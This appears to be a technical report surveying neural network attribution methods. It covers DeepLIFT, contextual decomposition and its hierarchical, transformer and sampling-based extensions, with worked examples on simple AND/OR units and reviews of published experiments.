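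Using RevealCancel on every layer made the scores noisier. The min example helps show why. There, a ReLU whose output was 0 in both runs still passed back 1/2 and −1/2, which is how x₂ got its credit. Now suppose a ReLU acts as a motif detector that turns on only when its total input exceeds 2, and a random stretch of DNA contributes +3 and −3. The detector stays off in both runs, and Rescale gives every letter a score of zero. RevealCancel again passes back 1/2 and −1/2, although there is no motif. The arithmetic is the same in both networks, so the rule cannot keep the useful credit and discard the noise. Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using Rescale on the convolutional layers, where the motif detectors are, and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer, but this means the user has to know roughly what each layer does before choosing its rule.

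In an earlier DNA test, from the 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect the motifs GATA and CAGATG together. They printed the scores for one sequence, in which DeepLIFT found both motifs and gradient times input missed GATA. That version of DeepLIFT used the ReLU rule now called Rescale. One example was not enough to judge the rule, because it missed some motifs when they scored a whole test set a year later.

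### Two networks that compute the same function

The main theoretical objection to DeepLIFT is its lack of implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues trace to the chain rule. Gradients obey the chain rule, so backpropagation gives the same gradient however the function is broken into steps. Ratios of finite differences don't obey it in general, and DeepLIFT's chain rule for multipliers holds only by definition. The formula Sundararajan and colleagues give doesn't demonstrate this failure, because it describes a single chain of neurons, where the intermediate differences cancel. The failure arises when several inputs meet at one neuron.

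Their appendix has a valid example, with the input (3,1) and the baseline (0,0). The two networks below could differ only where x₁ is less than 1, but both output 0 there. Both output 1 at (3,1).

| | ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU on x₁: change in output / change in input | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| ReLU on x₂: change in output / change in input | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
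| Outer ReLU: change in output / change in input | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Rescale scores | (3/2, −1/2) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (3/2, −1/2) | (3/2, −1/2) |

The constant −1 is outside the ReLU on x₁ in one network and inside it in the other, and this alone changes the scores. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so the completeness check cannot detect the problem.

RevealCancel passes this test. It gives (3/2, −1/2) for both networks, as does the Shapley value. But it fails on another pair of networks, the OR unit and a rewritten version of it. For nonnegative inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − a) + ReLU(1 − b) − 1). At (3,1), every neuron in both networks receives contributions of only one sign, so RevealCancel and Rescale give the same scores. These are (3/4, 1/4) for the original unit and (1/2, 1/2) for the rewritten one, where each input passes through its own ReLU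 and saturates before the network combines them. The first scores match integrated gradients and the second match the Shapley value, so which of the two methods DeepLIFT agrees with can depend on how the network implements the function.

One defence is that such differences may be small in practice. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features from an input and compared the change in the output with the sum of the features' scores. They tested networks for digits, photographs and film reviews, using a hundred sets of each size and about a thousand inputs from each dataset. Rescale and integrated gradients were very highly correlated, especially on simple models, with one exception described below. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also describes the two methods as remarkably similar in practice, but it cites Ancona and colleagues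 and the DeepLIFT paper for this claim.

There is also good evidence that DeepLIFT's scores depend on the whole network, unlike those of some other methods that propagate scores backwards. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) replaced the parameters of image networks with random ones, starting from the last layer. This changes the predictions, so the explanations should change too. Of the eight or so backward-propagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT's explanations changed as they should. Many of the others pass back only positive scores, which amounts to multiplying a long series of matrices with no negative entries. Such a product tends towards a matrix that gives the same pattern whatever the later layers contribute. This doesn't happen with DeepLIFT because positive and negative scores mix on the way back. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT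 failed too, as their theory predicted. However, depending on the parameters is only a minimum requirement for an explanation.

Neither defence answers the objection. If DeepLIFT's scores change after retraining, we cannot tell whether the network now computes a different function or the same function in a different way. With integrated gradients, a change in the exact scores means the function has changed. This difference matters when comparing models or using the scores to draw conclusions about the world, but it matters less when searching one fixed network for likely faults that will be checked afterwards. In that case, DeepLIFT's saving in computation may be more important.

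### Products, max-pooling and attention

The exception in the tests by Ancona and colleagues was a recurrent network whose gates multiply one activation by another. The Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, and a product has two. If we use the ordinary gradient at the product, completeness fails. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (2,1), with a baseline of zeros, the output is 1 but DeepLIFT's scores are (1,1), which add up to 2. Integrated gradients gives (3/4, 1/4). Ancona and colleagues advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on networks with such products, and *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats the warning that it behaves erratically on them.

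A rule for products that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016 avoids this failure. For y = uv, the multiplier of u is the baseline value of v plus half the change in v, and vice versa. The rule splits Δu × Δv, the part of the change in y that belongs to both factors together, evenly between them. In the example, u and v both go from 0 to 1, so each has a multiplier of 1/2. The scores become (1/2, 1/2), which again add up to 1 and equal the Shapley values. Even so, the 2017 paper lists recurrent networks among its open questions.

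Attention layers in transformers also multiply values by weights, and the product rule can divide the credit between them. But the weights come from a softmax, in which every output depends on every input. Layer normalization, which rescales activations by their own spread, also mixes all its inputs, and the Rescale rule covers neither operation. The 2016 paper has a more general rule that gives all of a neuron's inputs the same multiplier, but this makes little sense for a softmax, where raising one input increases the corresponding output and lowers the others. An implementation for transformers needs additional rules, or it has to use the gradient and lose the guarantee of completeness.

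Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations, is a problem for DeepLIFT even in ordinary image networks. The 2016 rule assigns the whole change to the activation that is largest at the input. Suppose two activations are 2 and 5 at the baseline, and 2 and 1 at the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 2, and the rule assigns this fall to the activation that stayed at 2. Because that activation did not change, no multiplier can produce the right contribution. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that the largest activation at the input is generally not the largest at the baseline. Their software can treat the layer as average pooling during the backward pass. In this example, however, the average falls by only 2 while the maximum falls by 3, so the scores no longer add up to the full change.

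In the 2017 experiments, the digit network used convolutions with larger strides instead of max-pooling, and the DNA network used average pooling. The paper leaves open how best to propagate scores through a maximum, and its results don't show how well DeepLIFT works on networks that contain one.

### DeepLIFT in genomics today

DNA sequences were among DeepLIFT's first applications, and researchers still use it in genomics. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) lists three common ways to score the letters of a sequence: gradients, simulated mutations, and additive contribution methods such as DeepLIFT. Researchers often then combine scores from many sequences, for example with TF-MoDISco, a tool that clusters recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs. Koenen and Wright also describe DeepSHAP, a variant that averages DeepLIFT's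 scores over many baselines to approximate Shapley values.

The most direct recent test of DeepLIFT is unfavourable. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, applied it and four other methods to three large DNA models that predicted where five proteins bind. For one model and one protein, they masked the DNA letters in each method's order of importance. The prediction fell fastest with the order from simulated mutations, and DeepLIFT was one of the two slowest methods. They also measured how much each method's highest-scoring stretch overlapped the motif recorded in a binding-site database. On one of the models, all five methods did reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long, clear motif. For GATA1, which DeepLIFT's inventors had used in their simulation, the median overlap was only about 0.2 to 0.4, and for two proteins with motifs that resemble the surrounding DNA it was close to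 zero.

Every method failed on the hard cases, not only DeepLIFT. These failures don't prove that the explanations were wrong, because a model may predict binding from the general composition of the DNA, and an accurate explanation of that model would miss the motif. But the results do undermine the assumption that DeepLIFT is a close substitute for integrated gradients in modern models. Across all the models and proteins, no two methods had an average rank correlation above 0.373. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the 20 most important letters, with a similarity of 0.494. This measure divides the number of shared positions by the number of positions in either list, so the two methods shared about 13 letters out of 20, not fewer than half as Zhou and colleagues describe it. The two methods therefore largely agree on the most important letters but disagree about the rest of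 the sequence, a much weaker match than Ancona and colleagues found on simpler networks.

Few researchers would notice such disagreements. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract data from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method, nearly half judged the explanations by eye, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory.

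To study interactions, genomics researchers have had to go beyond DeepLIFT's scores. Nagai and colleagues note that additive scores cannot capture cooperation between motifs or the effect of the spacing between them. One remedy is DFIM, a method from 2018 that changes one part of the sequence and measures how the scores of the other parts change. The AND and OR units show why this helps. When a is 1, DeepLIFT gives b a score of 1/2 in both units. When a is 0, b's score is 0 in the AND unit and 1 in the OR unit. Switching a on therefore changes b's score by +1/2 in the AND unit and −1/2 in the OR unit, which is half the surplus in each case. This method requires another run of DeepLIFT for every part of the sequence that we change.

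## Contextual decomposition and the agglomerative hierarchy

A researcher has to run DeepLIFT again with one part of an input changed to find out whether two parts work together. Contextual decomposition (CD) scores a group of features directly, in one forward pass. Murdoch and colleagues developed it because scores for single words did not adequately explain how a network processes a review. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", for example, "favorite" is strongly positive by itself, but the four existing methods they tested scored it as neutral or negative. Only CD gave "my favorite" a positive score and "used to be" a negative one.

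A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases and more than a million sets of words, too many to show a score for every group. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, cite work in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people prefer explanations that are simple but still informative. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), searches for a small number of groups worth showing and arranges them in a tree.

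### Splitting every activation in two

The user picks a group of features, such as a phrase. Contextual decomposition (CD) runs the network on the whole input and splits every activation h into two parts, h = β + γ. β is the part that comes from the group alone, and γ is everything else, including whatever the group and its surroundings produce together. At the input, β contains the group's values, with zeros for all other features, and γ contains the rest. Each kind of layer has a rule for computing its outgoing β and γ from the incoming ones, and the two must add up to the true activation. The group's score is the value of β at the logit.

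Murdoch and colleagues wrote their rules for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the memory and each new update to it. Suppose we have already written a gate i and an update g as sums of a part from the phrase and a part from the rest. Multiplying them gives four terms:

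(i_β + i_γ) × (g_β + g_γ) = i_β·g_β + i_β·g_γ + i_γ·g_β + i_γ·g_γ

Only the first term goes to β. The other three involve something outside the phrase, so they go to γ. By convention, a bias times a phrase term counts as part of the phrase, but a bias times a bias does not.

This is how CD captures an interaction such as negation. Suppose i comes entirely from "not" and g entirely from "good". When we score either word alone, the other factor comes from outside the group, so the product goes to γ. When we score "not good", both factors come from inside the group, so the product goes to β. Subtracting the two words' scores from the phrase's score therefore leaves exactly the product.

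Writing a gate as a sum takes an extra step, because its activation function is curved. For two contributions y₁ and y₂ to a tanh, Murdoch and colleagues assign to y₁

½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule uses the same average over orders. When one of the contributions was a bias, always adding it first gave better results.

The resulting β also depends on words outside the phrase. It is multiplied by the LSTM's output gate, which depends on every word read so far and is not itself decomposed, because decomposing it did not improve the results. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on CD to measure how far words depend on each other, calls the decomposition an approximation and lists the division of credit between the phrase and its interactions with its context as one source of error.

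### Phrases that disagree with the review

Murdoch and colleagues tested the phrase scores on film reviews from SST, a dataset in which people have labelled phrases as well as whole reviews. They looked for phrases that made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to it. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. CD scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leaving words out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases.

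The comparison may be unfair to integrated gradients, which needed a lot of adjustment. After consulting its inventors, Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled each review's scores. Like the comparisons with objects marked in photographs, this test scores a method by how well it matches human judgment, which may differ from how the network used the phrase.

To measure negation, they subtracted the CD scores of the negation word and the words it negates from the CD score of the whole phrase. This is the surplus, computed with CD scores instead of joint effects. It clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". When the scores came from leaving words out instead, the two groups overlapped around zero.

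### New rules for image networks

Singh and colleagues extended CD to the layers of convolutional networks:

| Layer | New β |
|---|---|
| Linear or convolutional, with weights W and bias b | Wβ + b × \|Wβ\| / (\|Wβ\| + \|Wγ\|) |
| ReLU | ReLU(β) |
| Max-pooling | The β of whichever activation is largest in the full network |

In each case, the new γ is the layer's true output minus the new β. The linear rule divides the bias between the two parts in proportion to the size of each part's contribution, while the LSTM rules treat the bias as a separate contribution. The ReLU rule keeps only ReLU(β), as if the group were always added first. The LSTM rule would average ReLU(β) with ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ).

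Singh and colleagues first extended the LSTM rules directly, but this worked badly on deep ImageNet networks. The heat maps were noisy, and some regions that should not have mattered got unrealistically large scores. Dividing the bias reduced the noise, and the new ReLU rule removed the extreme scores. Neither change made much difference on smaller networks. The evidence for both changes is weak because it rests on the heat maps looking more sensible, and a heat map can look sensible just by matching what people expect.

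The rules imply that in a network of linear layers and ReLUs with no biases, β is exactly what the network would compute if every feature outside the group were zero. The CD score is then the joint effect of the group, with zeros as the baseline. Singh and colleagues use the name "build-up" for setting the other features to zero and running the network directly. In an example from a photograph classifier, they found that CD resembled build-up in the early layers but differed from it in later ones. The differences must come from the biases and the max-pooling.

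Max-pooling can make CD's score for a group very different from what the group would produce by itself. Suppose the layer pools two activations, 5 and 3, and the group contributes 1 to the first and all 3 of the second. The first activation is larger in the full network, so CD gives the group 1. By itself, the group would have produced a maximum of 3. CD still avoids DeepLIFT's problem with this layer, because CD runs the network only on the actual input.

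### Growing groups from single features

ACD builds its tree from the bottom up:

1. Score each feature by itself with CD and put it in a queue, with the highest scores first.
2. Take the best group from the queue, along with any others close to it, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word or pixel, in every possible way.
4. Put the extended groups in the queue, ranked by gain, which is the CD score of the extended group minus the score of the group it grew from.
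5. Go back to step 2.

For text, the search ends when it has selected every word. For images, it runs for a set number of rounds and then merges the remaining groups one by one. Each CD score takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so for ImageNet photographs Singh and colleagues started from 14-by-14 superpixels (blocks of neighbouring pixels) instead of single pixels.

They illustrate the idea with "not very good". Suppose the phrase has these invented scores, where positive numbers mean positive sentiment: "good" 2, "very" 0.5, "not" −1, "very good" 3 and "not very good" −2. "Good" leaves the queue first. Its only neighbour is "very", so "very good" enters the queue with a gain of 1 (3 − 2). This is higher than the scores of "very" and "not", so "very good" leaves next. Adding "not" changes the score by −5 (−2 − 3), and the whole phrase goes at the top of the tree. The tree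 shows that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" reverses the result.

The gain differs from the surplus because it includes the added feature's own score. In this example, "not" scores −1 by itself, so only −4 of the −5 comes from its combination with "very good". Even in a purely additive model, where no features interact, extending a group by an important feature would produce a large gain. The later description in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) defines an interaction score as the combined group's score minus those of the original groups, which is closer to a surplus. For its queue, however, the published algorithm subtracts only the score of the group being extended. The tree therefore mixes main effects with interactions, and separating them requires comparing each group with its parts.

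### A misread review and a hockey puck

Singh and colleagues used the trees to look for faults in two networks. One was an LSTM that had wrongly classified a negative film review as positive. The tree showed that the LSTM scored both of the review's main phrases correctly, "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrong only when the two phrases were combined. Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them.

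That is possible, but joining a positive phrase to a negative one can also give a positive total just because the first outweighs the second. To tell which happened, we would have to check whether the joint score is higher than the sum of the two phrases' separate scores. Either way, the tree narrows down the fault in a way word scores could not, because it shows that the network scored both phrases correctly on their own.

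The other network classified photographs, and had labelled one of a hockey player as "puck". ACD found separate patches on the puck and on the player's skates that counted towards this class. The score for "puck" stood out from the scores for the other likely classes only when the two patches merged. Singh and colleagues infer that the network had learned to treat skates as strong supporting evidence for a puck. Relying on skates is reasonable for ImageNet, where pucks and skates often appear together, but could cause errors elsewhere. One could check the inference by covering the skates and seeing whether the label changes.

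ACD also extracted phrases from the whole SST validation set, and each phrase's score was averaged over its appearances. The most positive phrases included "a pretty amazing accomplishment", the most negative included "ultimately a pointless endeavour", and all the top phrases listed have the right sentiment. In a small survey of graduate students, ACD compared well with other methods on some tasks.

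### Stability under adversarial attack

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Singh and colleagues tested whether such changes also disturb the tree. They ranked the pixels of handwritten MNIST digits by when they joined the tree, before and after an attack, and correlated the two rankings. Each tree explains one class, so they averaged the results for the original class and the class predicted after the attack. For comparison, they built trees with the same search but scored each group by occlusion, which sets the group to a reference value such as zero and measures how far the output falls. The results below are averages over 100 predictions.

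| Attack | ACD | Same search with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.590 | 0.131 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |

The search is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the CD scores. Singh and colleagues take the result as evidence that the tree captures fundamental features of the image and is largely unaffected by the noise that attacks exploit.

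But a stable explanation isn't necessarily correct. Ranking the pixels by brightness, without using the network at all, would do very well on this test because slightly altering the image would barely change the ranking. The attacks also changed the network's answer. An explanation that stays nearly the same when the answer changes from 0 to 6 may describe the digit well, but it does little to explain why the answer changed. The low correlations for occlusion are also ambiguous. Occlusion could be an unstable measure, or it could be responding to real changes in how the network processes the image, and a test on one small digit network can't determine which.

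### How the bias split hides an interaction

CD scores show no interaction for the AND unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), even though the unit is a pure interaction. The following calculation is original to this report and uses the CD rules for image networks.

To score {a} at (1,1), we start with β = 1 from a and γ = 1 from b. They are equal in size, so each gets half of the −1 bias. This leaves β = 1/2, which passes through the ReLU unchanged. By symmetry, {b} also scores 1/2. For the group {a,b}, β is 2 and γ is 0, so β gets the whole bias and the score is 1. The surplus from these scores is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, but the true surplus is +1.

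| Rule | {a} | {b} | {a,b} | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias divided in proportion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole bias to the group | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average over orders, as for LSTMs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The bias of −1 makes this unit an AND because it blocks either input alone. Dividing the bias between the inputs lowers each one's threshold to 1/2, which a single input can pass. Always giving the group the whole bias would make the surplus correct, but this would be the same as running the unit with the other input at zero. The older averaging rule doesn't divide the bias, but it still misses the interaction because it credits each input with half of their joint effect.

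The same problem arises whenever a ReLU is on and all the contributions to it are positive. The proportional rule then gives every group a share of the output proportional to its contribution. These shares always add up, so the surplus is zero however strongly the inputs depend on each other. At (2,1), for instance, the AND unit's inputs score 4/3 and 2/3, the same as under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

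CD does find the interaction when a network computes AND by cancellation. The function min(a,b) = a − ReLU(a − b) matches the AND unit on binary inputs but has no bias. At (1,1), CD scores {a} as 0, {b} as 0 and {a,b} as 1, so the surplus is +1. A surplus of zero could therefore mean that the features don't interact, or that the network implements their interaction with a threshold.

The OR unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), has a different problem. At (1,1), its ReLU outputs 0, and both β and γ are zero before the final constant of 1 is added. The rule then divides this constant in the ratio 0 to 0, which is undefined. An implementation has to choose a convention, and the unit's whole score depends on that choice.

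### What the search can miss

ACD extends a group only by adding neighbouring features. In "not a film that anyone would call good", CD could score "not" and "good" together, but ACD would score them together only as part of the whole phrase. The columns in a table of patient records have no natural neighbours, so the user would have to define some.

The search is also greedy. It starts with features that score highly by themselves and keeps the extensions that score best at each step. Two features that matter only in combination rank low at first, and an image search may reach its limit before it tries them together. Singh and colleagues point out that the search works with any method of scoring groups, so a better score could replace CD, but this wouldn't remove either restriction.

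Words and pixels may also be the wrong units to score. In their 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues describe TRIM (transformation importance), a method that rewrites the input in another form, such as the frequencies that make up an image, and puts the reverse transformation in front of the network. CD can then score groups of frequencies instead of patches of pixels, without retraining the network.

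Each new kind of layer needs a new rule, and many different rules meet the requirement that β and γ add up to the activation. Other researchers object that a phrase's score still depends on the sentence around it, and their attempts to fix this led to the methods in the next section.

### Contextual decomposition in transformers

Attention layers are harder to decompose because they multiply activations together and pass them through a softmax. In an attention head, each position has a query, a key and a value. The head compares a position's query with the keys, uses the softmax to turn the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou et al., 2024) extended CD to attention in a method called CD-T.

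The queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so CD-T uses the proportional bias rule for them. It then computes the β part of the attention output from the β parts alone:

- The β of each comparison is the product of the β of the key and the β of the query, with the usual scaling.
- The β of the weights is the softmax of those comparisons.
- The β of the output is the β weights times the β values.

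At every step, γ is the true result minus β. Working through the equations by hand shows a side effect when the group is a single word in the first layer. When another position attends to this word, the query comes from that position, so the query's β is zero, and so is the β of every query-key comparison. The softmax of a row of zeros gives equal weights. With ten positions to attend to, β gets a tenth of the word's value, whether the head gave the word 1% or 90% of its attention. The difference from the true result goes to γ, as an interaction between the word and the position attending to it.

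Hsu and colleagues use CD-T mainly for circuit discovery, where the group is the activation of an attention head instead of a set of words. They split the head's output into its average over a set of prompts (γ) and its deviation from that average (β). They trace β forward to see how much of it reaches the model's answer. The heads with the largest effect become the next targets, and the search works backwards through the model, pruning heads that do not help. For heads inside the model, they rank importance by the size of β relative to γ, ignoring the sign.

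The tests of CD-T used small language models and three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand: choosing the right name in a sentence, giving a year later than one already mentioned, and completing the documentation of a Python function. CD-T's rankings matched the manual circuits with an average score of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, whereas ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, often took hours. Edge attribution patching was about as fast as CD-T, but it was slightly less accurate on two of the tasks and needed more attention heads to match the full model's performance. The manual circuits performed better than those from either method at the same size.

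In another test, Hsu and colleagues' circuits beat at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained up to about 60% of the model's heads. They summarise this as "80% more faithful", but the test measures how often a circuit beats random ones, not how much more faithful it is. They also describe their equations as free of approximation. The parts do add up exactly, but how to divide an activation is still a choice. For example, when β and γ have opposite signs at some position, CD-T sets one to zero and gives the other their sum, to keep the calculation numerically stable.

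Interest in CD-T has grown partly because attribution patching needs carefully matched pairs of prompts. *Beyond Patching* lists contextual decomposition among the recent methods that don't need them, and *CircuitKIT* recommends its own version of CD-T to users who have only ordinary prompts. The original experiments still used some altered prompts. For the task with names, Hsu and colleagues computed their averages from sentences with random names substituted.

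In a test on the names task with GPT-2 Small, the *CircuitKIT* version found a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour well. It scored 0.894 when the other components had their values from an altered prompt and 1.000 when they were set to zero, where 1 is full recovery. But none of the circuit's top 15 components was among the 15 attention heads of the known circuit. Twelve were MLPs, the layers between the attention layers, which process each position separately. The circuits from edge attribution patching and its variants contained 60% to 67% of the known heads.

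Part of the explanation is that Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so MLPs could not displace them. That doesn't explain why the three attention heads in the top 15 were also the wrong ones. Nor do the approximations that *CircuitKIT* documents, because they concern rotary position encodings and gated MLPs, and GPT-2 has neither. The test covers one model, one task and one random seed, so a fault in the new implementation remains possible. If there is no such fault, the circuit that CD-T finds depends heavily on which components are included in the ranking.

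## Hierarchies from sampled contexts and from splitting

In a CD score, β should come from the chosen phrase alone. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that the surrounding words also affect β. They want the scores in a hierarchy to be non-additive, meaning that a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores, and context independent, meaning that a phrase gets the same score whatever sentence it appears in.

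They need context independence because they measure the interaction of two phrases by the surplus of their scores. If the score of "good" changes when "not" is next to it, part of the interaction is already in the score of "good", and the subtraction removes it.

### Where the context enters

CD's rule for the sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM averages the phrase's effect over two orders, one with the phrase first and one with the rest of the sentence first. The second order makes the phrase's new contribution, β, depend on the rest of the sentence's contribution, γ. ACD's ReLU rule doesn't use γ, but its linear rule divides the bias in proportion to the sizes of Wβ and Wγ, so β still depends on γ.

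For example, if a stays at 1 in the AND unit, both rules give {a} a score of 1/2 when b is 1 and 0 when b is 0.

### Averaging over sampled contexts

Jin and colleagues replace the actual context with an average over many plausible ones. Their N-context independent importance of a phrase p is

φ(p) = average over c of [s(p, c, r) − s(∅, c, r)]

Here c is a replacement for the N words next to the phrase, r is the rest of the sentence, s is the model's score for a class, and ∅ means the phrase is masked out. Once N covers the whole sentence, r is empty and the score no longer depends on the original context.

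The simpler of their two methods is sampling and occlusion (SOC). It works as follows:

1. Remove the words next to the phrase. For "very" in "The film is very interesting", with N = 1, these are "is" and "interesting".
2. Fill the gaps with words from a language model, which takes account of the phrase and the remaining words. Jin and colleagues used an LSTM that they had trained on the classifier's own training texts.
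3. Run the classifier on the new sentence, then again with padding symbols in place of the phrase, and record the difference.
4. Repeat with other sampled words and average the differences.

The SOC experiments used N = 10 and 20 samples per phrase, so each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier. SOC needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture.

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It runs the classifier on the sampled sentences and records h, the input to each activation function. It then carries out CD for the phrase, but at each activation function it computes

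β′ = average over the samples of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)]

where σ is the activation function. This is the change in the function's output when the phrase's part is taken away, averaged over contexts. SCD treats the multiplications in an LSTM in the same way. CD gives a product of a phrase term and a context term to γ, while SCD gives it to the phrase, averaged over the sampled contexts. The score of "good" therefore includes its typical effect in combination with its neighbours. SCD does not decompose the softmax in a transformer's attention layers.

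Neither method builds a tree by itself. For film reviews, Jin and colleagues scored the phrases in the grammatical trees that come with the SST dataset. For TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, they used ACD's search. With SCD scores, the search found that "a sister" followed by a person's name led an LSTM to predict that two people were siblings, a pattern it missed with CD scores.

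### Agreement with word weights and sentiment labels

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM and on BERT, a transformer. In the word test, they correlated each method's word scores with the coefficients of a linear model that predicts the label from the words in the text. In the phrase test, they correlated phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings from SST.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
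|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase fed in alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

SOC and SCD did far better than CD and ACD on BERT. On the LSTM, their lead was small except over ACD. The results were more extreme on TACRED, where CD's word scores for BERT had a correlation of 0.005 and SOC's had 0.80, although plain occlusion also reached 0.76.

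The word test favours context-independent scores because a linear model has one coefficient per word, whatever the sentence. Jin and colleagues also tried a version of their score that averages over training sentences containing the word instead of using a language model. This version came first in four of the six word tests, with a correlation of 0.91 for the LSTM on Yelp reviews. It did worse on phrases, since most long phrases never recur in the training data.

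The phrase test is weak evidence about interactions, because GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with ideas from the Shapley value, only adds up word scores and still matched SCD on BERT. Like the earlier phrase test of CD, the test also relies on human judgment, which can count against a faithful explanation. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deleted the questions from a reading comprehension test. Their model still gave the same answer 64% of the time, so a faithful explanation of that model would look wrong to a person.

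If context were CD's only problem, averaging each word's CD score over all its appearances should fix it. On the LSTM, averaging cut SOC's lead over CD in the word test from 0.10 to 0.05. On BERT, it cut the lead only from 0.39 to 0.26, so something else was wrong too. CD was designed for LSTMs, so the BERT result may partly reflect how Jin and colleagues adapted it to a transformer.

Feeding the phrase in alone is also context independent and takes much less computation. Jin and colleagues show its weakness by training an LSTM on extra examples in which single words had the opposite label. The model classified whole reviews as accurately as before, but this simple method's word correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.38. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 because they always give the model input that resembles a full sentence.

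### Sampling can reverse the sign of an interaction

Averaging over contexts makes a phrase's score independent of any one particular neighbour, but neighbours still affect it. The following calculation, which is original to this text, uses the AND and OR units to show why this matters.

Suppose we score a with SOC, and the sampler sets b to 1 with probability q and to 0 otherwise. In the AND unit, masking a lowers the output by 1 only if b is on, so a scores q, and by symmetry so does b. Masking both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the pair scores 1. In the OR unit, masking a lowers the output only if b is off, so each input scores 1 − q.

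| | Each input | Pair | Surplus from SOC scores | True surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND unit | q | 1 | 1 − 2q | +1 |
| OR unit | 1 − q | 1 | 2q − 1 | −1 |

The sign of the surplus depends on the sampler. If q is below 1/2, both signs are correct. At 1/2, both surpluses are zero and SOC cannot distinguish the units. Above 1/2, the AND unit looks redundant and the OR unit looks synergistic. SCD gives the same scores if we leave the bias out of β, because each unit has only one ReLU.

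This is probably harmless for negation, because few of the contexts that a language model supplies for "good" contain "not", so q is low. The risk is greater for words that nearly always occur together. If we score one word of a fixed expression, a good language model will usually put the other word back, and the expression will seem to have less joint meaning than it does.

Padding the whole context would make q zero and give the correct surplus on both units. But in the SST experiments, padding the context gave much lower correlations than sampling the same number of words. The correlations also rose with N and then levelled off, which Jin and colleagues attribute to words rarely interacting with distant words.

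They acknowledge that context independence turns their explanations into global ones, which describe the model's average behaviour. I think this is a real drawback for someone who wants to know why a model misclassified one review. If a word had an unusual effect in that review, an average over other contexts will mostly hide it.

### Splitting at the weakest interaction

In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) hold, by contrast, that the interaction between two phrases depends closely on the rest of the text, so the interaction score should reflect that context. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and splits it repeatedly until only single words remain. Like SOC, it needs only the model's outputs. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) had already built hierarchies for any model by training a small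 network to imitate it and reading the interactions from that network's weights.

At each step, HEDGE considers every current span of text and every place to cut it, and makes the cut with the lowest interaction between the two halves:

minimum over spans, minimum over cuts, of φ(left half, right half)

Chen and colleagues use the Shapley interaction index for φ. It is a weighted average of the surplus over different sets of the other spans, where the spans in each set are present and the rest are padded. Each extra span doubles the number of sets, so they include only two neighbouring spans in the calculation.

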